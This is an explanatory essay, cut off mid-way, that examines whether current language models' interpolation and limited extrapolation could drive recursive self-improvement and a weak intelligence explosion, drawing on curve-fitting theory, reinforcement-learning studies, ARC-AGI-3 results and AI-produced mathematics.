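# Interpolation, extrapolation and recursive self-improvement: can current AI models drive a weak intelligence explosion?

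## The argument and its terms

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. For decades people discussed it as something that would start once machines had overtaken humans, but the discussion has since moved to existing models. AI companies use these models to write code, run experiments and prepare data for the next ones, and some researchers think this could make AI progress speed up by itself for a while. Some sceptics hold that models cannot go beyond their training data, so current models have little to offer their successors. Others hold that each improvement will be harder to find than the last, so AI progress will not accelerate even if models do improve their successors.

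The classic statement of the argument is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that human intelligence would fall far behind. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that Good assumed this process would repeat, with each system building a successor that is better than its maker at building systems.

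Good assumed a machine that was already better than the best engineers, so he did not have to show that it could improve AI. Today's models are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. An argument that starts from them has to establish what the work of improving AI consists of and show that the models are good at that kind of work.

### How a new model is made

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. In *pre-training*, engineers run the network on an enormous body of text and code and repeatedly adjust the numbers to bring its predictions closer to the actual text. The remaining error is called the "loss". In *reinforcement learning*, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug or solving an equation. An automatic test, called a scorer, checks whether, or how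 well, each answer works, and the training procedure then makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

Researchers do a lot of trial and error before and after these two stages. They first test changes to the network design, data mix or training method on small models, because a full training run is too expensive to risk on an untested idea. They combine the changes that worked in the full run, then evaluate the new model on sets of test problems and look for faults, which they use to decide what to try next.

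AI can help with all of this, though not equally. A model can write the training code and speed up the low-level programs that run on the chips. It can produce synthetic training data, write practice tasks for reinforcement learning, launch experiments and read the results. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the work into engineering and research. Anthropic reports that in engineering, Claude can find the method when people supply a goal. In research, it reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing the goals.

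That account comes from a company describing its own product, but Nathan Lambert, who is much less excited about the consequences, sees a similar division. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, he expects models to take over basic optimisation, including the settings of training runs and minor experiments, but doubts that they will supply the new paradigms that he thinks further categories of AI require.

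### The argument in five steps

The case for an explosion driven by current models runs as follows:

1. Models interpolate well and extrapolate a little.
2. Much of AI research needs no more than that.
3. So models can improve their successors.
4. Each successor improves the next by enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding improvements.
5. No other input, such as computing power, data or human judgement, holds the loop back.

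*Interpolation* here means giving answers for cases that lie between, or recombine, the examples in a model's training data. *Extrapolation* means giving correct answers for cases outside the range or kind of those examples. The *training distribution* is the range and mix of examples from which the training data come. Suppose a model's training data include thousands of training programs and many papers on training methods. If the model writes a program that combines one paper's method with another's schedule, it is interpolating, even if nobody has written that program before.

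The boundary between interpolation and extrapolation is less clear for bigger ideas. Most parts of the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, were already known when it appeared in 2017, but the design as a whole looked like a break with the past. Someone who counts it as a recombination of known ideas, and therefore as interpolation, will think interpolation can advance AI research much further than someone who counts it as extrapolation.

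The second step concerns only "much" of AI research, so it doesn't depend on how we classify the Transformer. Anthropic's essay gives the usual defence of this step, which is that ideas on the scale of the Transformer arrive years apart, and in between "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again". This account is plausible and comes from people who do the work, but it doesn't measure how much of AI progress comes from the routine part.

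Anthropic raises the natural objection to its own argument, that the work still done by humans matters most. *Research taste*, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort, may determine whether fast execution leads to progress. Lambert adds that agents are good at optimizing a single metric, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together across many metrics at once.

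Anthropic answers that even if Claude never acquires good taste, each researcher now steers far more work than before, and that this implies "compounding acceleration". "Compounding" is overstated, because if every researcher steers five times as much work, the lab gets at most a one-time fivefold speed-up. For the gain to compound, each new model has to increase the amount of work each researcher can steer again, by enough to make up for the harder problems that remain. This is the fourth step, and it has to be argued for separately.

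Steps one to three therefore establish recursive self-improvement only in a loose sense, because they put no lower bound on the size of the improvements. For example, a model might make its successor 1% more efficient, the successor might make the next model 0.5% more efficient, and so on, with each gain half the previous one. Every model would improve the next, but the total gain would be only about 2%, even if the process continued forever.

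An explosion also needs steps four and five, which Good passes over when he writes "unquestionably". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a series of economic models to argue that even machines that can do all of AI research need not set off an explosion, if ideas become harder to find or some input becomes a bottleneck. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers identified a premise close to the fourth step, which he called the "proportionality thesis". It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (recounted in Cunningham, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). In this strong form the thesis is easy to doubt, because a model twice as capable may face problems four times as hard.

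People who accept the first three steps still disagree about the last two. Lambert grants that models are already performing self-improvement, but he calls it "lossy" because he expects friction to reduce the gain so much that progress will look closer to linear than exponential. By contrast, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that, on the available evidence, feedback could overcome diminishing returns. This claim assumes that AI automates AI research, which is much more than current models do. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for progress to accelerate by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

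### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Some of the disagreement is about words. In a note for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, two of the economists' co-authors complain that the term "recursive self-improvement" has caused a lot of confusion. Everyone uses it for feedback in which models' abilities help improve models. Some people apply it to any such feedback, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that develops its successors with no human help. Anthropic's essay uses the term in a narrower sense, so it can report that Claude speeds up the company's work and also state that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. Ord uses the term broadly, including cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out.

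*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that labels such as "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" conflate very different ambitions. "Self-improvement" may refer to a model revising its own answer or to a model conducting AI research.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who works at OpenAI, distinguishes weak from strong recursion in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. *Weak recursion* means that a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to make iron, railways carried the materials for more railways, and programmers write software with software. Ball considers this the normal course of technology and one of the strongest forces in its history. *Strong recursion* means that a technology can plan and carry out the development of its own successor, which has never happened as far as anyone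 knows. Ball reads METR's October 2026 study of Anthropic as good evidence for weak recursion and almost none for strong.

Ball distinguishes weak from strong recursion by who is in charge of the work, not by how fast it goes. Evidence of weak recursion therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, because a lab whose human managers set every goal could still speed up year after year if each model made those managers more productive than the last one did. Strong recursion wouldn't guarantee an explosion either. An AI system that designed its successor without help might produce something only slightly better, and progress could then gradually stop.

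For this reason Cunningham and colleagues avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and ask about *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up even if computing power and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

### Weak and strong explosions

The phrase "weak intelligence explosion" has no settled definition. Cunningham reviewed 28 publications, from Good's paper to June 2026, and does not include the phrase among the terms he lists. A workable definition is self-sustaining acceleration that produces several years of progress at the old rate in about one year, then slows down as it reaches limits. A *strong* intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration that continues until it produces systems far beyond human ability, within months or less.

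Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, describe a scenario close to the weak version, in which software advances alone compress several years of AI progress into one. Leopold Aschenbrenner describes something close to the strong version in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects automated researchers to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and AI to go rapidly from human level to vastly superhuman. Some economists, including Cunningham and colleagues, reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Ord, who works with equations for this kind of growth, is not sure that anyone in the field expects it in reality. Something will stop any real explosion, and the practical question is how much progress happens first.

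If current models mostly interpolate, recombining known methods, they may work through the useful combinations very quickly and then find few left. Progress would jump and then slow until a person or machine had a new idea to combine with the rest. That would be a weak explosion at most, and whether there are enough useful combinations for even that is an open empirical question.

A small example shows how an explosion differs from a single speed-up. Suppose two labs each make 10 units of progress a year. The first adopts AI tools and then makes 20 units every year, so after three years it has made 60 units instead of 30. This is a single speed-up. The second lab is in an explosion: with the same chips and staff, it makes 20 units in the first year, 40 in the second and 80 in the third, which together would have taken fourteen years at the old rate. If its rate of progress then levels off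 or falls, the explosion was a weak one.

The two labs look the same in the first year, because each reports that AI has doubled its rate of progress. The condition about chips and staff matters just as much. If a lab goes from 20 to 40 to 80 while buying twice as many chips every year, the chips may explain the whole increase. Real AI companies have been adding computing power quickly, so a rising curve of progress doesn't by itself show that the feedback sustains itself.

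### Three feedback loops

AI can speed up its own development by more than one route. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three:

- In the *software* loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods, which yield better AI.
- In the *chip design* loop, AI does the research work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and better chips then train and run better AI.
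- In the *chip production* loop, AI and robots build the factories and make more chips.

The loops have different delays. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, and refinements after pre-training take much less. Introducing a new chip design into existing factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months. Building new factories takes years. Forethought expects AI to automate the loops in the same order, because software work is entirely virtual and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows, while chip production needs advanced robots.

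The loops can also combine. A software loop too weak to accelerate alone might accelerate once AI improves the chips as well, because computing power would no longer be fixed. But that would be slower and would depend on far more than language models. The argument from current models is mainly about the software loop, because it is the only one of the three that can run on the chips a lab already owns.

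## What a neural network does between and beyond its data points

The case for an intelligence explosion starts from the claim that models interpolate well and extrapolate a little. The terms come from curve fitting, where interpolating means estimating values between measured points and extrapolating means estimating values beyond them. A small neural network can do both and is simple enough to work through by hand.

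In a network with one input, x, and one layer of hidden units, each unit multiplies x by a number, adds a constant and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The graph of one unit is a flat line that bends once into a slope. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs, so its graph is a chain of straight segments with at most one bend per unit.

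If this network is fitted to y = x² using data from −1 to 1, it might end up with ten segments of width 0.2 whose ends lie on the curve. The largest error inside the interval is then 0.01. The last segment runs from (0.8, 0.64) to (1, 1) with a slope of 1.8, and if there are no further bends, it continues at that slope and reaches 4.6 at x = 3. With more and shorter segments, the slope approaches 2, the slope of the curve at x = 1. Beyond that point, the network then follows the line y = 2x − 1, which gives 5 instead of 9 at x = 3 and 19 instead of 100 at x = 10.

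More data from the same interval doesn't fix this. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted x² between −3 and 3 with a network of twelve hidden units. Increasing the data from 5 points to 150 cut the error inside the interval from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends in use only rose from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly put the bends in better places and contained no information about the function outside the interval.

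The line has a finite number of bends, so it must eventually become straight, but it could still have followed the curve for a while past x = 1. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explains why training doesn't produce this. It analyses gradient descent, the usual method of repeated small adjustments, in an idealised two-layer network of infinite width. Training then amounts to a known statistical method that predicts from similarity to the training points, and with ReLU units these predictions approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin. The proof covers only this idealised case, but in experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line fitted the predictions almost perfectly (R² above 0.99) just outside the data.

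### Building the right structure into the network

If the true function continues as a straight line, this behaviour is right. Xu and colleagues found that, beyond the training data, ReLU networks fail on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions but succeed on linear ones, provided that the training data vary in every direction. As an example of data that don't, they give a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. Some combinations of features are missing, and the network may extrapolate wrongly in those directions.

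Rocha and colleagues generalize this to the criterion that a network extrapolates correctly when it can represent the true rule exactly and the data determine that rule. The function |x| consists of two straight pieces that meet at one bend, so a ReLU network trained on data from both sides of the bend extrapolates correctly at any distance. A sawtooth with fifty teeth is also made of straight pieces, but a network trained on only three of the teeth can't place the other forty-seven.

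How the curve continues beyond the data also depends on the type of hidden unit. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a two-layer network whose units square their input extrapolated x² well, but a four-layer version did not, because stacking squares produces higher powers. Transformers often use a smoother unit called GELU, which does no better than ReLU far from the training data. Rocha and colleagues trained a network of 64 GELU units on x² between −3 and 3, and at x = 200 it gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

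Structure taken from the problem itself is more useful. A classical algorithm finds the shortest route through a road network by repeating one step: for each town, it adds each neighbour's best known distance to the length of the connecting road and keeps the smallest total. Xu and colleagues used graph neural networks, which pass numbers between connected points in a similar way. If the design already includes the minimum, which is nonlinear, the trained parts only have to learn addition, which is linear, and the network then works on graphs with sizes and road lengths outside its training data. A version that sums over the neighbours instead has to learn the minimum from examples and extrapolates poorly.

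The researchers got a similar result by changing the inputs. Networks that predicted the motion of bodies under gravity did badly on unseen masses and distances when given raw masses and positions. They did better when given the gravitational term computed from those same numbers, which added no information but made the task nearly linear.

In both cases someone already knew which structure was right. Rocha and colleagues argue that this is true of the common remedies in general, and that larger scale alone won't replace the human designer. Xu and colleagues, however, name extensive search over designs as the alternative to expert knowledge. This alternative matters for recursive self-improvement because an AI system can search over designs if there is a way to score the results.

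Neural networks can also approximate some curved functions outside their training data. *Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) studies holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their values in one region determine their values beyond it. The training inputs run from −1 to 1 in every dimension. The paper proves that for suitable polynomials and neural networks, the error on a larger box, from −w to w in every dimension, goes to zero as the training set grows.

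The size of the box depends on the function's smoothness. Let z = w + √(w² − 1). For the error to shrink roughly in proportion to one over the number of examples, the main condition is (z³ − 1) × B < ε, where B is the sum of the function's roughness in each input and ε is a limit set by its overall smoothness. The factor z³ − 1 is 7 at w = 1.25, a quarter beyond the training range, and about 197 at w = 3, three times the training range, so the function must be far smoother to reach the larger distance. The networks in the proof imitate polynomials, so they again have built-in structure. But when a standard network was trained on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, more data also reduced its error outside the training range, though more slowly than inside it.

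### The convex hull

With a single input, the meaning of "between the data points" is obvious. A photo has thousands of inputs, one or more per pixel, so the phrase needs a definition. Under the *range* definition, which Xu and colleagues use, a case counts as extrapolation if it falls outside the support of the training distribution, the region that training cases can come from.

The geometric alternative uses the *convex hull*, the smallest convex shape that contains all the data points. For pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new point lies in the hull if it equals a weighted average of the data points, with non-negative weights that add up to one. By the *hull* definition, a model interpolates when the new point is in the hull and extrapolates otherwise. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives this definition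 in an appendix and reports finding no existing one in machine learning.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, made the hull definition well known by showing that models almost never interpolate in this sense. They measured how many test images lay in the hull of the training images in three standard collections, and the share fell towards zero as they included more pixels. The same happened as they used more of the 512 numbers in a trained network's internal representation of each image. With 10 of those numbers, picked at random, at least 90% of test images were in the hull. With 30, the share was 14% for handwritten digits and at most 1% for the two photo collections.

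To explain this they cite a 1988 theorem about points scattered uniformly in a d-dimensional ball. In their version, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull if there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d data points, and almost surely inside if there are more. For 100 dimensions the threshold is about 1.1 × 10¹³ points. However, the original theorem is about a different event, that none of the points lies in the hull of the others. *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer* (2018) gives a simple version of that result, in which this event has a probability above 1 − α if there are fewer than √(α × 2^d) points. So in 100 dimensions, the probability that none of 10¹⁴ points lies in the hull of the others is more than 99%.

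Getting a *new* point into the hull takes far more data, because the hull has to fill a good part of the ball. The hull is covered by small balls, one for each data point, whose diameters run from the centre of the big ball to the data points. Each small ball has at most 1/2^d of the big ball's volume, so with N data points, the chance that a new point lands in the hull is at most N/2^d. In 100 dimensions with 1.1 × 10¹³ points, where the 2021 paper's version of the theorem puts the turning point, that chance is less than one in 10¹⁷. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) puts the number of points needed to fill most of the ball at roughly d^(d/2), which is 10¹⁰⁰ for 100 dimensions. The mistake therefore makes the 2021 paper's case look weaker than it is. Real images don't fill a ball evenly, though, so the paper's measurements on images are better evidence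 than the theorem.

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull is a poor predictor of whether a model will fail, because models do well on test images outside it. How far outside the hull an input lies may still matter. For an idealised ReLU network, *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* (2025) distinguishes a zone near the hull, where the error stays under control, from the region beyond it, where the error has no bound.

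### The learned manifold

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library and wrote a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, holds that deep networks interpolate along a curved surface. *Fundamentals of machine learning*, a summary of a chapter in Chollet's textbook by its publisher, Manning, explains this view using handwritten digits. Almost every possible arrangement of pixels is noise, and the arrangements that look like digits form a thin, connected surface, or *manifold*, among them. One can morph a digit into another along this surface and see a valid digit at every step, whereas the pixel-by-pixel average of two digits usually isn't a digit. Training gives the network an approximation of the surface. By the *manifold* definition, a model interpolates when a new case lies between known cases along the surface. Chollet infers that deep learning models can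 only make sense of inputs very close to their training data.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested this view against the 2021 paper. He took image classifiers whose last hidden layer had 128 units and used a second network to compress that layer's activity to eight numbers, sometimes four, while keeping the classifier's accuracy. In this compressed space, the great majority of test images lay in the convex hull of the training images, so the same kind of model now counted as interpolating.

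Part of this result follows from having few dimensions and many data points, which will almost always put most test images in the hull, whatever the network has learned. In the 2021 experiments, even a random projection of the raw pixels onto 10 dimensions put more than 80% of test images in the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to the training data predicted accuracy better than hull membership did. This finding is more informative, and it supports Chollet's emphasis on nearness, at least for small image classifiers.

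*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) applies the idea to another space, where two inputs are close if small changes to the network's weights would affect its outputs for both in similar ways. After training, the digits the network had seen formed clear groups in this space, while the unseen digits 5 to 9 stayed mixed together. That fits the manifold view, but it is a weak test because training did not reward the network for telling the unseen digits apart.

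### Different verdicts on the same model

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) gives an example in which nearly all the data lie on a circle, and the convex hull of any finite sample excludes almost all the other data. A variant of this example shows how the three definitions differ. Suppose every training point lies on a circle, one short arc of the circle has no training points, and the network has learned that the data form a circle.

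| New point | Range | Hull | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the circle, between two close training points | Interpolation | Extrapolation | Interpolation |
| On the circle, in the stretch without data | Extrapolation | Extrapolation | Interpolation |
| At the centre of the circle | Extrapolation | Interpolation | Extrapolation |

The claim that models only interpolate therefore has at least three meanings. It is false under the hull definition for practically every model that works with images. Under the range definition, if we take the claim to mean that a model is only right inside its range, it is true of the ReLU network fitted to x² and false of the shortest-path network. The manifold version is the hardest to refute and the closest to what sceptics usually mean. It is also the hardest to apply to AI research, because nobody has mapped the surface on which known training methods lie,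 so we can't tell whether a proposed method falls between the old ones or off the surface.

Given the same points between −1 and 1 as in the curve-fitting example, a language model may instead write the formula y = x², which is correct for every x, including x = 3. Writing down a familiar formula is interpolation by any ordinary standard, yet the formula extrapolates. Much of AI research produces programs and formulas of this kind, so a model that only recombines known pieces could still produce methods that work far outside its training data. It would have to pick the right pieces, and the curve-fitting example doesn't show how often a language model does that on an unfamiliar problem.

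## Language models on problems unlike their training data

To test a language model on problems unlike its training data, researchers need to know what those data contain. This is hard with the largest models, because their training data include a large share of what people have put online and the companies don't publish the details. Some researchers therefore train small models on artificial data they create. Others test the large models on newly invented games, or on mathematical problems that were unsolved when training ended.

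### Small models with known training data

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) applied the first approach to *chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The researchers tested whether these steps still lead to correct answers when a problem differs from those in training. They built an artificial environment called DataAlchemy, trained language models in it from scratch, and varied the test problems in task, length and format.

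Suppose, for example, that every training problem gives the model a string of four letters and asks it to move each letter one place forward in the alphabet, twice. Reversing the string would be a new task. A string of six letters, or a third round of moves, would be a new length. The same problem with different wording or extra symbols would be a new format. A person who understood the procedure would find the changes in length and format trivial.

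The study concludes that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution, and that its success depends on how far the test questions differ from the training data. On this account, a model learns to write steps that resemble those in its training data, and these steps work as long as the problem also resembles the ones it trained on.

Because the researchers made the training data, they could be sure which test problems lay outside the training distribution. But results on small models may not carry over to frontier models. If a model was trained only on four-letter strings, its data fit both the rule "move every letter" and the rule "move the first four letters". A frontier model's training data includes text about strings of every length in many programming languages, so a six-letter string is inside its training distribution, and it could write a short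 program that handles any length. The study is good evidence of how small models perform outside their training distribution, but it can't show which problems lie outside the training distribution of a frontier model.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Labs also train frontier models with reinforcement learning on tasks that can be scored. If this training gives models abilities they did not get from pre-training, labs could take them beyond human-written text by setting them harder and harder tasks. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, the models are still limited to the abilities they got from pre-training.

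To find out which is true, researchers compare the trained model with its *base model*, the model as it was after pre-training, and give both of them many tries at each problem. The measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k tries is correct. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time usually fails on a single try, but it has about a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries. The chance that all 256 tries fail is 0.98^256, or about 0.6%.

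With this many tries, a base model can overtake a trained model that easily beats it on single tries. Here are invented figures for two problems, A and B:

| Model | A, per try | B, per try | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

After training, the model solves A easily but can no longer solve B. It scores much higher on a single try, even though it can solve only half as many problems as before.

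Yue and colleagues reported this kind of narrowing in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). The range of problems a model could solve often shrank as reinforcement learning went on. The base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning, so the researchers treat the base model as an upper bound. Six popular training algorithms performed about equally well, and all stayed far below that bound. *Distillation*, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, did add new patterns of reasoning, but it is little help to the lab with the strongest model, which has no stronger one to train on.

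ProRL, a paper from May 2025, argued the opposite, that reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve if it runs for long enough. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training with a curriculum, which usually means starting with easier problems and moving to harder ones. The order could matter because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. If a model makes 16 tries at a problem that it solves once in 10,000 tries, the chance of even one success is about 0.16%, so it learns almost nothing. If practice on easier problems first raises its success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 56%.

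Part of the dispute is about what counts as an ability. A base model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, so in a literal sense it can already produce nearly every solution. But a solution that comes up once in a million tries needs about 700,000 tries for an even chance of appearing, and if training makes it routine, most people would say the model has gained an ability. Pass@k can also overstate the base model's ability because it counts lucky guesses. If the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 23% chance of finding the right one within 256 tries.

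How useful a model is for improving AI often depends on whether the lab has a way to score the model's answers. If it does, a success rate of 2% may be enough, because the lab can run 256 tries and keep whatever works. Otherwise, nobody can pick out the few right answers, and the model becomes useful only once training has raised its success rate to something like 90%.

### Games without instructions

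ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to infer the rules and the goal by experimenting, then plan how to win. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, designed the games to require only basic prior knowledge, and people can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%.

By September, OpenAI's new flagship model had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a second harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, Astra scored 99.9%, compared with 54.8% on the standard harness at the same effort setting. The games were equally unfamiliar both times,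 so most of Astra's failures on the standard harness seem to have come from losing track of its earlier reasoning.

ARC Prize also counted actions, because a program that tries everything will eventually find a solution. It had tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could solve the games.

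Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It described each game in its own compact notation, with coordinates, rules and ordered lists of moves. In a separate set-up that allowed it to run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, extended it to handle combat and moving patrols, and wrote another script to check its predictions against what happened. Astra combined familiar material, such as coordinates, logical rules and search algorithms, into a program that worked for a game it had never seen, much as a model that writes down y = x² gets values right far outside the points it was given.

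This is strong evidence against the idea that language models fail whenever the rules are new. It is weaker evidence about research, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize points out that they lack real-world complexity. Anyone can also play the public games, so a developer could train a model on similar ones, which would make the scored games more familiar to the model than they look.

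### Open Erdős problems

An unsolved mathematical problem is a more demanding test because no complete solution exists for a model to remember, but someone has to check that the problem really is unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős problems, had listed them as open because he did not know of a solution.

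A year later, Bloom helped build a controlled test, which he and Adamczewski describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*. It consists of 68 conjectures that Bloom chose from the 652 problems still open on his site in August 2026. He chose the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting, and only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, $300 of computing and 72 hours, with no internet access or human help.

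A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra solved three more.

One of these three was Problem 1, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The task is to find how small the largest number in a set of n numbers can be. Doubling each time gives 2^(n−1), but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, with a largest number of 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best previous construction had reached about 22%. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, however small, some sets stay below it. It used linear algebra to build increasingly large matrices whose determinants shrink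 towards zero, and turned these into the sets. Nobody had found this construction in 95 years, though it could be called recombination because linear algebra is a standard tool.

The repeated attempts also show that the model can fail once on a problem it solves on another attempt. Astra solved Problem 74 in all six attempts and Problem 126 in all four, but it solved two others in only one attempt out of three. It completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none. If every attempt had a 1.7% chance of success, there would still be a 5% chance that all 172 would fail, so many more attempts might solve some of these conjectures. But at $300 each, 256 attempts at one problem would cost about $77,000.

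The scores probably understate what the models can do in mathematics, because a model may find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, another famous Erdős problem, in 18 pages of ordinary mathematics. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite.

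When proofs aren't formally checked, experts have to sort the good ones from the bad. First Proof, another test, uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In its second round, thirty referees judged 39 submissions from four AI systems, and 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimates that the models in the first round solved about eight problems between them and produced thousands of pages of garbage. He adds that models sometimes bury a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation.

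### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, most of them by an unreleased model, that claim full or partial solutions to open problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. If each group answered one problem, the success rate would be about 9%, but this figure is rough because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant and some are partial. Most results came from one fixed procedure that used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes exceptions for some of the most famous problems.

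OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others.

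About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest depend on human checking, which has been slow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), one mathematician said a manuscript on one of his favourite problems was unintelligible and that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

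A computer can confirm that a Lean proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that this statement expresses the original problem. The accompanying paper may also contain a different argument from the Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

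The Erdős benchmark offers some outside evidence about the October release, because Bloom had picked its problems beforehand and OpenAI could not choose them to suit its model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and that many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release. OpenAI's model did not work within the benchmark's $300 budget, so the 17 solutions do not count as a score under its rules. But they suggest that a good part of the release is serious mathematics.

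OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One proves the Kakeya conjecture, a question about rotating a needle in a small space, in every dimension. Another proves that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. OpenAI has kept this 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

The third is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that no algorithm can solve certain logic puzzles much faster than by exponential search. OpenAI published the argument with a Lean version, and three specialists, two of whom helped develop the hypothesis in 1999, are due to check it (Inc. Russia, citing The Verge). Researchers had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so if the disproof holds up, a language model has contradicted an assumption made in most of the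 relevant papers in its training data.

### Whether recombination is enough

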